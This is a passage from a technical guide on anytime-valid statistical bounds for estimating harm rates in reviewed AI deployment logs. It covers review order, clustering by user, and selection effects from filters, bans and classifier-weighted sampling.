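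The team can replace the average of past labels in $V$ with any prediction it makes before seeing the next label, such as one based on trends or the time of day. Better predictions narrow the intervals, and the coverage holds even if the predictions are bad. When harm is rare, better predictions help little, because each harmful interaction adds nearly a full unit to $V$ whether the team predicted a rate of 0.1% or 0.5%.

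Betting needs more care. Podkopaev and Ramdas write that the betting approach requires all labels to share a common mean. This is true when the stakes vary, but a constant stake against one fixed tolerance still works. With stake $c$ and tolerance $m$, the expected multiplier at review $i$ satisfies

$$1+\frac{c\,(m-p_i)}{1-m}\;\le\;\exp\!\left(\frac{c\,(m-p_i)}{1-m}\right).$$

Dividing the capital by the product of these expected multipliers gives a fair game, to which Ville's inequality applies. So in at least 95% of reviews, the capital stays below

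$$20\,\exp\!\left(\frac{c}{1-m}\sum_{i=1}^{t}(m-p_i)\right)$$

at every $t$. If the capital reaches 20 in one of these reviews, the sum must be positive, which means that the average chance of harm so far is below $m$. The half-stake bet with a fixed null mean is therefore safe in time order, and it still needs 595 harmless reviews at a tolerance of 1%.

If the stakes vary, the sum weights each interaction by its stake. Suppose a team stakes nothing on its first 1,000 conversations, which each have a 5% chance of harm, and half its capital on each later conversation, which has no chance of harm. Its capital reaches 20 at review 1,595, when the average chance of harm so far is still 3.1%.

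*Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound for the same average that holds only approximately, in large samples. In the paper's illustration, a 90% version follows an average that swings up and down over time. When harm is rare, the sample has to be large enough to include many harmful interactions. The formula contains a tuning constant ρ, and after $t$ conversations with no harm found, the margin at α = 5% is $2.45/(\rho t)$. At ρ = 10, an extreme setting that the theorem allows, 25 harmless conversations bring the upper limit below 1%. If the true chance of harm is 5%, about 28% of reviews begin with 25 harmless conversations and so produce an upper limit that is too low.

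*Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) gets narrower intervals by guaranteeing them only up to a chosen maximum sample size. That suits a log of known length, but the intervals are also large-sample approximations, so they are a poor choice for a team that has found only two harmful conversations.

When a team reviews logs in random order, it may keep the lowest upper bound so far, because the harm rate being bounded stays the same. Doing this in time order is an error, because that rate changes as the review proceeds and an old bound applies only to the interactions read by then. More generally, *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026), a paper on the error rate of prediction methods under changing conditions, allows any running bound that lets the conditional mean change over time.

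### Ten days and one update

Suppose a closed log covers ten days with 10,000 conversations each. On each of the first nine days, 10 conversations are harmful, a rate of 0.1%. Before the tenth day the operator installs an update, and 2,000 of that day's conversations are harmful, a rate of 20%. The log contains 2,090 harmful conversations, so its harm rate is 2.09%, more than twice the tolerance of 1%.

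A team that reads in time order with half stakes will typically see its capital reach 20 after about 690 reviews, or at about 1:40 a.m. on day one if traffic is even. The capital is certain to reach 20 that day, because it would do so by review 1,981 even if all ten of the day's harmful conversations came first. If the team then announces that the log's harm rate is below 1%, the announcement will be wrong every time.

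If the team shuffles the log first, the chance of a false all-clear is at most 5%. Here it is about one in 100,000, because the true rate is well above the tolerance.

The average chance of harm in the first 690 conversations was below 1%, so the result is consistent with the theorem. When logs are read in time order, the guarantee covers only the conversations already read, so it was a mistake to apply it to the other 99,310.

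Reading more of the log does not help until very late. The running average stays at 0.1% until the end of day nine, when the upper limit of Howard and colleagues' interval is about 0.16%. The average reaches 1% only after about 4,260 conversations on day ten. A team that kept its lowest upper bound would still report 0.16% after reading the entire log. The interval computed at that point runs from about 1.9% to 2.3%, although the team has counted every harmful conversation and knows that the log's rate is 2.09%.

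### Newest first

If the team works through the log from newest to oldest, it reviews the bad day first. At half stakes, its capital collapses and never recovers, so there is no false all-clear. The team avoids that error only because the bad day happened to come last. If the 20% day had been the first of the ten and the update had fixed the problem, a newest-first review would give a false all-clear after about 690 conversations, even though the whole log's harm rate would still be 2.09%.

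Reading newest first makes sense for a team that cares about the system as it is now, because the bound then covers an average over the most recent conversations. But the chances of harm in that average are conditional on what happened later. If the operator closes accounts after a harmful conversation, the fact that a user never came back is already evidence about that user's last conversation, and the average becomes hard to interpret. The newest conversation also changes every day, so a team that starts again each morning computes a new bound each time, with a new 5% allowance for error. Over 14 independent restarts, the chance of at least one false all-clear could be as high as 51%.

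Restarting is useful when the goal is instead to raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare a lower bound on the running risk with a limit based on the model's earlier performance, and warn the operator when the bound exceeds it. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests the average risk over all steps so far. Such an average reacts slowly after a long good period. In the ten-day log, the lower limit of the interval from Howard and colleagues would typically pass 1% about 5,080 conversations into day ten, roughly twelve hours after the update. If the team had started a fresh interval that morning, its lower limit would have passed 1% after about 210 conversations.

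The team doesn't know when a change will come, so Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a separate test at every time point and raising the alarm when any of them rejects. With this method, false alarms will eventually occur, and the team can control only the average time before one does. Small changes also take much longer to detect. In a simulation in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the average delay varied with the inverse square of the increase in the model's loss, so an increase half as large took about four times as long to detect.

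### Every hundredth record

Systematic sampling means taking records at a fixed interval, such as every hundredth. In the ten-day log, this gives 1,000 conversations, 100 from each day. About 20 of the 100 from day ten are harmful, so a team that reads the whole sample will notice the problem. But if the team reads in time order and may stop early, about 95% of half-stake reviews end in an all-clear before reaching day ten.

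Cycles in the traffic cause a different problem for samples taken at fixed intervals. Suppose a service logs exactly 100 conversations an hour, and the only harmful ones are the first two, which a scheduled job produces at the top of each hour. The harm rate is 2%. A sample of every hundredth record always takes the same position within the hour, so 98 of the 100 possible starting points give a sample with no harmful conversations, and the other two give a sample in which every conversation is harmful.

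If the team picks the starting point at random, the estimate is correct on average, since 2% of the samples show a rate of 100%. A running bound still fails because it treats the 1,000 labels as separate pieces of evidence, when only the starting point was chosen at random. At a tolerance of 1%, the half-stake review gives a false all-clear 98% of the time. Shuffling the sampled records afterwards doesn't help, because it makes the bound valid only for the sample's harm rate.

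Real traffic is rarely this regular, and when harm changes slowly, a systematic sample can represent a log very well. But the team would have to know the cycles to be sure. Cycles also matter when choosing which period to review. Howard and colleagues note that many online experiments run for at least a week to allow for weekly patterns. The team can't get the rate for a full week from a log that covers only Monday to Friday, even if they shuffle it.

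### Repairs and their costs

The table gives the number of reviews needed for an all-clear on a ten-day log with 10,000 conversations per day. The figures are for half stakes, a tolerance of 1%, α = 5% and no harm found.

| Procedure | Harmless reviews needed | What the all-clear covers |
|---|---|---|
| Time order, claim limited to what was read | 595 | Average chance of harm in those 595 conversations |
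| Shuffle the closed log | 593 | Harm rate of the whole log |
| Shuffle within each day, every day must pass | about 5,800 | Harm rate of each day and of the whole log |
| Time order, rate rises by at most 0.05 points a day | 769 | Average chance of harm over the ten days, if the limit is correct |

Shuffling the closed log takes no extra reading, but the team can't start until day ten is over. Reviewers also lose the context of the surrounding conversations unless their tool displays them.

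If the team shuffles the conversations within each day, it can begin as soon as the first day closes. It runs a separate bet for each day and gives the all-clear only once all ten have passed. Each bet can use the full 5%, as with several kinds of harm, because a log with a harm rate of 1% or more has at least one day at 1% or more, and that day would have to pass for the team to give a false all-clear. The day after the update would fail almost immediately, since one in five of its conversations is harmful.

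This takes about 580 harmless reviews for each day, ten times as many in total as a single shuffle of the whole log. It is also a stricter standard. A log with a harm rate of 1.5% on one day and 0.1% on the other nine would most likely fail, even though its overall rate is 0.24%.

The team can instead average the daily upper bounds, weighting each by its day's share of the conversations. All ten bounds then have to hold at once, so each gets an error allowance of 0.5%. With 300 harmless reviews on each day, every daily bound is about 3.4%, and so is the average. With 3,000 harmless reviews from a shuffled log, the bound would be 0.20%. The average is much higher because it allows for all ten days being near their upper limits at once, which is very unlikely. If the team needs only a single number at the end of the period, shuffling the whole log once is much better.

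Limiting the claim to the conversations that were read takes no extra work, but the wording has to be exact. An accurate version might say, "With 95% confidence, the average chance of harm in the first 690 conversations of 1 September was below 1%." This is of some use for checking a new release in its first hours, but it doesn't apply to September as a whole.

The last option is to assume a limit on drift. Suppose the chance of harm is constant within a day and rises by at most 0.05 percentage points from one day to the next. The average over ten days is then at most 0.225 points above the first day's rate. To show that the ten-day average is below 1%, the team has to show that the first day's rate is below 0.775%, which takes 769 harmless reviews. (The log's actual harm rate may still differ from this average by a few hundredths of a point, by chance.) If the rate could rise by 0.2 points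 a day, the team would have to show that the first day's rate is below 0.1%, which takes about 6,000 harmless reviews. Above roughly 0.22 points a day, the drift alone could push the average past 1%, so no number of first-day reviews would be enough.

A team cannot tell from the labels from day one whether its drift limit is right. It could base the limit on earlier logs, but those are least informative when the operator changes the model, as in the ChatGPT data of Williams and colleagues. A drift limit is easiest to defend for a period in which the model, its instructions and its users all stayed the same. The team should print the limit next to the result.

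### Can the labels show that the order doesn't matter?

A sequence of labels is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable. Shuffling guarantees this. If a log in time order were already exchangeable, reading it from the top would be as good as reading it in random order, so a reviewer might test for exchangeability instead of shuffling.

The main problem is that a test can use only the labels the team has already read. In the ten-day log, the first 690 labels show no trend because there was none that night, and they contain no sign of the update nine days later. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, describe the opposite case, where the change comes at the start. If the first label has a 10% chance of being 1 and all later ones have a 20% chance, the sequence is not exchangeable, but no test can reliably detect this. They conclude that no test has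 power against every departure from exchangeability, and that a useful test must be designed to detect a particular kind of pattern.

Even then, ordinary betting doesn't work. Ramdas and colleagues prove that if a bettor's capital cannot grow on average at any step under any constant harm rate, it can never grow at all, because any changing sequence of chances can be pieced together from steps that each look like some constant rate. They instead take the probability of the labels under a mixture of models in which the chance of a 1 depends on the previous label, and divide it by their probability under the constant rate that fits best in hindsight. This ratio can grow when the labels cluster, but if they are exchangeable, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

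In one simulation, the chance of a label being 1 jumped from 10% to 40% halfway through 10,000 labels. By the end, the evidence against exchangeability corresponded to a p-value below $10^{-20}$. The test uses pairs of neighbouring labels, and such a sequence contains about 850 pairs of consecutive 1s, compared with about 625 if the rate were a constant 25%.

If both rates are divided by 100, so that harm rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, the expected number of such pairs is 0.085, compared with 0.0625 at a constant rate. About 92% of these logs contain no such pair, so the test has almost no data for detecting the change, even though the harm rate quadruples as it did in the simulation. The test can also miss changes when 1s are common. In another simulation, the labels were independent and the probability of a 1 started above one half and drifted back towards it, but the test yielded no evidence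 of the change.

A test that compares the first half of the labels with the second would be better at detecting a single jump, but it also needs enough harmful interactions. If the order doesn't matter, four harmful interactions all fall in the second half about 6% of the time, and five do so about 3% of the time. The team therefore needs at least five to reject random order at the 5% level, even if all of them fall in the second half. At a harm rate of 0.1%, finding five takes about 5,000 reviews, while the half-stake review typically stops after 690. In 55% of cases that review stops without having found any harm. All its labels are then 0, so reordering them changes nothing, and no test based on them can detect a departure from random order.

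A rejection is still useful because it shows that the rate changed within the part already read and that the team should look for the cause. If there is no rejection, the team has learned very little and still has to shuffle the log before making a claim about all of it.

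## Logs in which a few users produce many interactions

One user may have thousands of conversations in a log, and these tend to resemble one another, forming what statisticians call a cluster. Clustering does not invalidate a confidence bound when the reviewer draws single conversations in random order from a closed log. It matters when the reviewer draws users and reads all of each user's conversations together, or when the team wants to make a claim about users who are not in the log.

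### Drawing single conversations

In a hypothetical closed log, 10,000 users have ten conversations each. All ten conversations are harmful for 200 of the users and none are for the rest, so the log's harm rate is 2%. A second log of the same size also has 2,000 harmful conversations, but each belongs to a different user.

If the reviewer shuffles the conversations, as in the model of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the chance that the next one is harmful depends only on how many harmful and harmless ones are still unread, not on who wrote them. Each sequence of labels therefore has the same probability in both logs, and so any bound calculated from the labels has the same coverage. With a tolerance of 1% and full stakes, a team gives the all-clear after about 299 harmless conversations, and the chance of this is 0.2% in either log.

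Abadie, Athey and colleagues demonstrated the same point for fixed-sample intervals in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017). They simulated ten million units in 100 clusters, with a treatment effect of +1 in half the clusters and −1 in the other half. They then drew a random 1% of the units, 10,000 times. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95.0% of the time. Intervals adjusted for clustering contained it every time, but their standard errors were about seven times as large.

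The draw still has to be random. Suppose one account wrote half of a log's conversations, all of them harmful, and every other user wrote one harmless conversation. A reviewer works through the shuffled list but skips users who have already come up, to avoid repetition. The reviewer soon reaches a conversation from the large account, labels it harmful and skips the rest of that account's conversations. At half stakes, the all-clear comes after about 734 labels, although the harm rate is 50%.

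A reviewer who finds a harmful conversation can sensibly open the rest of that user's history to investigate. But the reviewer should include those conversations in the calculation only when they come up in the shuffled order.

### Reading whole users

Reviewers often prefer to read everything a user wrote, because context makes a conversation easier to judge. Suppose a reviewer shuffles the 10,000 users of the first log, reads all ten conversations from each, and enters the 100,000 labels as if they were independent. At full stakes, if the first 30 users are all clean, their 300 harmless labels are enough to announce that the harm rate is below 1%. The chance of this is $0.98^{30}$, or 55%, so more than half of such reviews wrongly announce a rate below 1%, although the nominal error rate is 5%. At half stakes, the first 60 users must all be clean, and the chance of that is still 30%.

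The bet fails because it rewards the team for information the reviewer already had. In this log, once a user's first conversation turns out harmless, the other nine are certain to be harmless too. But the team still wins on each one at odds that assume a 1% chance that it is harmful.

The remedy is to make the user the unit and place one bet per user. The label becomes the harmful share of that user's conversations, a number $f$ between 0 and 1. The capital is multiplied by

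$$1+\frac{c\,(m_t-f)}{1-m_t},$$

which agrees with the earlier odds when $f$ is 0 or 1. The proof needs only values in a known range and users in random order. Since all users in this log have ten conversations, the average of their shares equals the log's harm rate.

| What the team reads | Clean units needed at full stakes | Conversations read | Chance of a false all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations in random order | 299 conversations | 299 | 0.2% |
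| Whole users, conversations treated as independent | 30 users | 300 | 55% |
| Whole users, one bet per user | 299 users | 2,990 | 0.2% |

Updating the null mean reduces the number of users needed from 299 to 294. At half stakes, a user with one harmful conversation out of ten raises the number of clean users needed by about nine.

To support the same claim here, reading every conversation from each sampled user takes ten times as much work as sampling single conversations. A reviewer who needs a user's other conversations only for context can draw one conversation at random, read the history around it, and label only the one drawn.

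### Intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

In the example, a user's conversations are either all harmful or all harmless. Usually the resemblance is weaker, and the intra-cluster correlation ρ measures it. This is the correlation between the labels of two conversations by the same user. If the overall harm rate is $p$, and a user with one harmful conversation has a chance $r$ of harm in another, then

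$$\rho=\frac{r-p}{1-p}.$$

With $p$ at 1% and $r$ at 20%, ρ is about 0.19.

Suppose a team reads $m$ conversations from each user. If one label has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of a user's labels has variance $m\sigma^2$ from the labels themselves and $m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$ from the pairs. Compared with independent labels, the variance of the estimated rate is therefore larger by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\rho ,$$

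called the design effect. With ten conversations per user and a ρ of 0.19, it is about 2.7, so 300 conversations are worth about 110 independent ones. With a ρ of 1, as in the worked example, they are worth 30.

When users have different numbers of conversations, $m$ is $\sum m_i^2/\sum m_i$, which gives large users much more weight than the average number per user does. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, with 500 from one user and one each from 500 others, the average is about two per user. Using that average as $m$ would give a design effect of 1.1 if ρ is 0.1. The correct figure is about 26, so the sample provides as much information as fewer than 40 independent conversations.

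Repeated attempts by AI agents at the same problem can have a high ρ. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark for scientific discovery, reports intra-cluster correlations of 0.66 and 0.69 for two models that each tried the same 80 problems three times. At those values, three attempts at a problem provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. These correlations are for task success, and correlations for harm could be quite different.

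The design effect is useful for planning, but dividing the number of conversations by it doesn't produce a valid running bound. The design effect describes a variance, and when harm is rare, the variance is a poor guide to the chance of reviewing many conversations in a row without finding harm. The team also has to know ρ, but a review that has found no harm contains no information about whether harmful conversations cluster.

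### The average user and the average conversation

If some users have many more conversations than others, the harm rate averaged over users and the harm rate over all conversations are different quantities to estimate. Suppose a log has 100,000 conversations, with two from each of 9,000 light users and 82 from each of 1,000 heavy users. The table shows the results if 2% of conversations are harmful in one group and none are harmful in the other.

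| Target quantity | Harm only among heavy users | Harm only among light users |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate over conversations | 1.64% | 0.36% |
| Average over users of each user's harmful share | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Users with any harmful conversation, if harm is independent | about 8% | about 4% |

With a tolerance of 1%, the first two rows lead to opposite conclusions in both columns. The conversation rate suits a team that cares about the total amount of harm, while the user average describes what a typical user encounters. Some agent evaluations deliberately use equal weighting. For example, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests coding agents on 140 software repositories and averages within each repository first, so that a repository with many test cases doesn't dominate the result.

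The one-bet-per-user method bounds the harm rate averaged over users, because every user is equally likely to come next. A team that reads all of each selected user's conversations but wants the harm rate over conversations can use a method from *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The paper bounds the misstated share of a company's money when some transactions are much larger than others. If users replace transactions and conversation counts replace money, the misstated share becomes the harm rate over conversations.

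One of their sampling schemes picks the next item with probability proportional to its size. The bet works as before, except that $m_t$ is now the share of all unread users' conversations that must be harmful if the null hypothesis is true. The running bound is exact for any pattern of harm.

The theory also allows drawing users with equal probability and reweighting each result by the user's number of conversations, but this can work badly. If one of 10,000 users wrote 20% of the conversations, the calculation multiplies the harmful share of that user's conversations by 2,000. The stakes must then be tiny to keep the capital from going negative if that user is drawn. Tiny stakes make sense here because a team can't show that the harm rate is below 1% while a fifth of the log may come from one unread user whose conversations could all be harmful. Drawing users in proportion to size usually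 selects the large user within a few draws, but the reviewer then has to read 20,000 conversations to find that user's harmful share. Drawing single conversations is therefore much better for such a log.

### Near-copies and agent runs cut into pieces

Conversations can also cluster by prompt. A scheduled job may send nearly the same prompt thousands of times, or a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards may circulate among many accounts. The bound remains valid despite these copies if the reviewer draws single conversations at random from the full list. If the team first removes near-duplicates, the bound applies only to the shortened list. In a log where half the conversations are harmful near-copies of each other and the rest are distinct and harmless, removing the copies reduces the harm rate from 50% to almost zero.

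The same issue arises when a team cuts long agent sessions into pieces to make labelling easier. Suppose each session yields 20 pieces, and 2% of sessions are harmful in every piece. A reviewer who reads session by session has a 74% chance of finding all 300 pieces from the first 15 sessions clean.

Real sessions are less uniform, but their steps are rarely independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results from coding, tool use and controlled reasoning tasks in which agents were more likely to make an error if they had already made one. It recommends treating each task as a cluster. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of how agents detect faults in their tools, clusters its results by task, using 24 tasks that recur across models, fault types and random seeds.

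Interactions can be grouped by session, sessions by user, and users by company, so a team has to decide which level to use as its unit. For a claim about a closed log, the unit is whatever the team sampled at random. If it shuffled sessions and read each one in full, the unit is the session, even if several sessions belong to the same user. Abadie and colleagues argue against choosing the largest possible clusters "to be safe", because this can make intervals unnecessarily wide even in large samples.

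### Users who are not in the log

Clustering affects any claim about future traffic, no matter how the team drew its sample. Suppose a team reads all 100,000 conversations in a month's log and finds 400 harmful ones, all from one account. The month's rate is exactly 0.4%. If the team treated the conversations as independent, it would estimate the underlying rate to be between 0.36% and 0.44%.

But the team has in effect observed only one event, the arrival of an account that produced 400 harmful conversations. If such accounts arrive independently, observing one in a month is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of 0.03 to 5.6 a month, which corresponds to harm rates of about 0.01% to 2.2%. Even that range assumes that every such account would produce 400 harmful conversations.

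Data from *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) show how much the standard error depends on the target quantity. The paper's baseline coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It solved 83 tasks in none of the eight runs and 10 in all of them, so most of the variation is between tasks. For four runs per task, treating all 512 runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points. That is too large for estimating how the agent would do on the same 128 tasks again, for which the paper's figure is 1.01 points. It is also too small for a new set of similar tasks, because the design effect is then about 3 and the standard error would be about 3 points.

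Abadie and colleagues stress that you can't tell from the sample which standard error to use, because that depends on whether the population of interest includes clusters outside the sample. The team has to decide whether its claim covers only the users in the log or other users too.

To cover future users, an analyst can model the users in the log as independent draws from the same population. The betting method can then use a fixed null mean for each user's share of harmful interactions, and it gives an exact running bound on the average share among future users. This assumption is strong because one person may run dozens of accounts, and heavy users often return the following month.

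Bounding the future conversation rate is harder, because a rare user with an enormous number of harmful conversations could dominate it. An exact bet is possible if the number of conversations per user has a known limit. If the limit is 1,000 and each reviewed user has ten conversations, all harmless, the simplest such bet needs about 29,700 users to bring the bound below 1%. This large sample size makes approximate methods attractive.

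### Cluster-robust running bounds

Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes*, gives a running bound that allows any dependence between conversations by the same user and does not need a limit on user size in the formula. For a harm rate, it starts from the pooled estimate. If user $g$ has $n_g$ conversations, $H_g$ of them harmful, then after $G$ users the estimate and its cluster-robust standard error are

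$$\hat\theta_G=\frac{\sum_g H_g}{\sum_g n_g},\qquad s_G=\frac{1}{\sum_g n_g}\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}\sum_g\left(H_g-\hat\theta_G n_g\right)^2}.$$

The sum adds up each user's conversations before squaring, so a user with ten harmful conversations counts as one large deviation instead of ten small ones. The interval is $\hat\theta_G\pm s_G\sqrt{\kappa_G}$, with

$$\kappa_G=\frac{(G-1)(1-u)}{u-a},\qquad a=\frac{\varphi}{\varphi+G},\qquad u=(\alpha^2a)^{1/G}.$$

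The interval is finite only once $u$ exceeds $a$. The team fixes the tuning number φ in advance. Setting it to about one eighth of the planned number of users makes the interval narrowest when that number is reached. For 1,000 users, the interval is then the estimate plus or minus 3.04 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary fixed-sample interval.

Suppose 1,000 users have ten conversations each, and all ten are harmful for five of those users. The estimated harm rate is 0.5%, and clustering by user gives an upper limit of about 1.2%. Treating every conversation as its own cluster would lower that limit to about 0.7%, and reviewers would conclude too early that the rate is below a tolerance of 1%.

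The theorem assumes that users are independent draws from one population. It also requires conditions on how much their totals vary, which hold if the number of conversations per user has a limit, even one the team doesn't know. A user enters the calculation only after reviewers have labelled all of that user's conversations. As with single conversations, the team should enter users in the shuffled order, not the order in which reviewers finish them, or light users will probably come first.

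The guarantee is asymptotic in the number of users, because the proof approximates the running total of the users' deviations by a sum of normally distributed steps. More conversations from the same users do not improve this approximation, because each user supplies one step, so ten users with 10,000 conversations each supply only ten. Lindon's error guarantee covers monitoring that starts after some number of users, with φ set in proportion to that number. The 5% bound on error holds only in the limit as that number grows, and he warns against starting with very few users.

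When outcomes are common, the approximation can work well. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated surveys in which each respondent picked a candidate at random from each of several pairs, so there was no real effect. They checked the results every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary cluster-robust tests wrongly found an effect in about 35% of the simulations, and the running version did so in fewer than 5%. But each outcome had a 50% chance of being 1, and harm in a deployment log is much rarer.

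When harm is rare, the number of users who have any harmful conversations matters more than the total number of users. If no user has any, the estimated variance is zero and ordinary normal-theory intervals shrink to zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) describe this failure for small benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They also found in simulations that adjusting for clusters does not restore the stated coverage when there is little data. Lindon's convention is safer because it gives no bound when the variance is zero.

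The problem returns when the first harmful user appears. After 500 users with ten harmless conversations each, the method still gives no upper bound. If all ten of the next user's conversations are harmful, it gives an upper bound of about 0.8%, so the team can report a rate below 1%, which it could not do before it found harm.

Checking the bound too early can push the error rate above 5%. Suppose exactly 1% of users are harmful in all ten of their conversations, the other users are clean, and the team has tuned the bound for 1,000 users but checks it from the start. If the team has found one harmful user, the upper limit first drops below 1% at user 414. About 8% of reviews give a false all-clear after finding only one harmful user, not counting those that go wrong later. If the team waits until user 1,000 to start checking, the total chance of a false all-clear by user 2,000 is roughly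 5%.

A team that expects to find only a few harmful users is better off making one bet per user. This method's bound on the average user's share of harmful interactions is exact at any number of users, and it works even if the team has found no harmful users so far.

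## Logs shaped by the monitoring process

Even with a perfectly random review order, the bound applies only to the records that reviewers can draw from, and monitoring affects which records those are. A classifier may send suspicious conversations to a review queue while nobody reads the rest. A filter may block a harmful reply, so the log shows only a refusal. A banned account produces no further records, and its old ones may disappear too. Some products keep no log, and analysts may exclude others, as OpenAI did with its enterprise and API traffic. Operators also delete old records under retention rules, sometimes before anyone has reviewed them.

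### Attempted, delivered and recorded harm

Attempted harm covers every harmful reply the model writes. Delivered harm covers only the harmful replies that reach a user, and recorded harm covers only those still in the log when the review starts.

Suppose users have 100,000 conversations in a month, and the model writes a harmful reply in 1,200 of them. A filter blocks 400 of these replies, and the log shows a refusal instead. The other 800 reach users. The operator then bans some accounts and deletes their 1,000 conversations, including 500 in which a harmful reply had reached the user.

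| Target quantity | Harmful conversations | Out of | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted harm | 1,200 | 100,000 | 1.2% |
| Delivered harm | 800 | 100,000 | 0.8% |
| Recorded harm | 300 | 99,000 | 0.3% |

A team with a tolerance of 0.5% can shuffle the 99,000 surviving conversations, read several thousand of them and correctly show that the harm rate in the surviving log is below the tolerance. But the rate users experienced was 0.8%. Shuffling can't correct this difference, because the 500 deleted conversations can't be sampled.

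The operator needs the rate of attempted harm to judge the model, and has to store blocked replies to measure it. Judging what happened to users requires the rate of delivered harm. To measure that, the operator can draw the review sample as conversations arrive and keep copies of the sampled ones, so that later bans and deletions don't affect the sample.

Harm that a ban prevented never happened, so no record of it is missing. The delivered rate describes the system with its bans in place. It doesn't measure what the rate would be if the operator stopped banning people.

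### Weighting by the chance of review

If the log keeps every record, the team can correct for reviewers reading some kinds more often than others. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of 100,000 logged conversations, and 8% of the flagged conversations and 0.1% of the other 90,000 are harmful. The log then contains 800 + 90 = 890 harmful conversations, a harm rate of 0.89%.

The team selects each flagged conversation with a 10% chance and each unflagged one with a 1% chance. It reads about 1,900 conversations and finds about 81 harmful ones, 80 of them flagged. The raw rate is 4.3%, almost five times the true rate, because more than half of the sample comes from the flagged tenth of the log.

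The inclusion probability of a conversation is its chance of selection, fixed before anyone knows its label. Write $\pi_i$ for this probability, $Y_i$ for the label and $R_i$ for an indicator that is 1 if the team selects conversation $i$ and 0 otherwise. The inverse-probability estimate of the harm rate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_iY_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Each harmful flagged conversation in the sample counts as 10, and each harmful unflagged one as 100. If the sample contains 80 harmful flagged conversations and one harmful unflagged one, the estimate is (800 + 100) / 100,000 = 0.9%.

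The estimate is correct on average but varies a lot from review to review. About 40% of reviews find no harmful unflagged conversations, and each one found adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate. The 90 unflagged harmful conversations make up a tenth of the harm but cause more than half of the estimate's variance.

### A running bound for weighted labels

The betting method also works with weighted labels. The team goes through the log in any order and lets a random number generator decide, with probability $\pi_i$, whether to review conversation $i$. To test a tolerance $m$, it multiplies its capital by

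$$1+\lambda\left(m-\frac{R_iY_i}{\pi_i}\right),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le\frac{1}{1/\pi_{\min}-m},$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest inclusion probability. The limit on λ keeps the capital from becoming negative. Every conversation in which the team finds no harm, whether it was harmless or simply not selected, adds a share $\lambda m$ to the capital. A harmful one costs about $\lambda/\pi_i$. If the team reviews everything, this is the same bet as in a simple review.

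Averaged over the random selection, the multiplier is $1+\lambda(m-Y_i)$, which is at most $\exp(\lambda(m-Y_i))$. By the same argument as for constant stakes in time order, in at least 95% of reviews the capital reaches 20 only if the harm rate among the conversations considered so far is below $m$. This guarantee requires a constant $\lambda$ but not random order, because the randomness comes from the selection. It covers conversations that had a chance of selection but that nobody read, though not those the team has not yet considered.

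The largest weight in the example is 100. With the 81 harms above and λ = 0.0075, about three quarters of its maximum, the upper bound on the harm rate after the whole log is about 1.4%.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) instead constructs its upper bound by weighting the harmless labels, so the team doesn't have to know the smallest inclusion probability. But in this example the bound would be about 8%, because each harmless conversation counts as 10 or 100 and the number selected varies by chance. The paper's refined version subtracts a prediction from each label before weighting it. If the prediction is always "harmless" and the settings allow for the largest weight, this version is essentially the same as the bet above.

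### Small inclusion probabilities

Since λ can't be much larger than the smallest inclusion probability, a single rarely sampled group slows the growth of the capital for the whole log. The table shows four ways to divide about 1,900 reviews. Each row assumes the expected number of harms in each group and uses the constant λ that gives the lowest bound.

| Flagged reviewed | Unflagged reviewed | Largest weight | Standard error | Running upper bound |
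|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 1,710 | 53 | 0.21 points | 1.5% |
| 475 | 1,425 | 63 | 0.15 points | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0.13 points | 1.4% |
| 1,810 | 90 | 1,000 | 0.31 points | 4.2% |

In the first row, every conversation has the same chance of being reviewed. Reviewing more of the flagged conversations helps at first, but the split in the last row is much worse than ignoring the classifier. It leaves only 90 reviews for unflagged conversations, so about 91% of samples contain no unflagged harm, and a single harmful conversation among those 90 would add one percentage point to the estimate.

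The third row has the smallest standard error but not the lowest running bound. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, warns that an allocation that minimises variance can widen a running bound if its largest weight is too big.

Using a model's uncertainty to choose which items to label may not narrow the intervals much. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) sets each item's chance of labelling according to how uncertain a prediction model is about it. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran its public code on a post-election survey and found that giving every item the same chance produced slightly narrower intervals than an equal mix of that rule and the uncertainty rule. On three other datasets, equal chances did about as well or better. Their analysis shows that a labelling chance $p$ enters the variance as $1/p$,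 so a very low chance adds a lot of variance when the prediction is wrong.

A good classifier probably helps more with rare harm than it did in those experiments. But the improvement in the table is only from 1.5% to 1.3%, which is too small to justify taking many reviews away from unflagged conversations.

### Why the chances must be fixed before the label

The selection rule may use anything known before the review, such as the classifier's score, the time of day or labels from earlier conversations. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) state in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* that the rule may not depend on the label the reviewer has yet to see.

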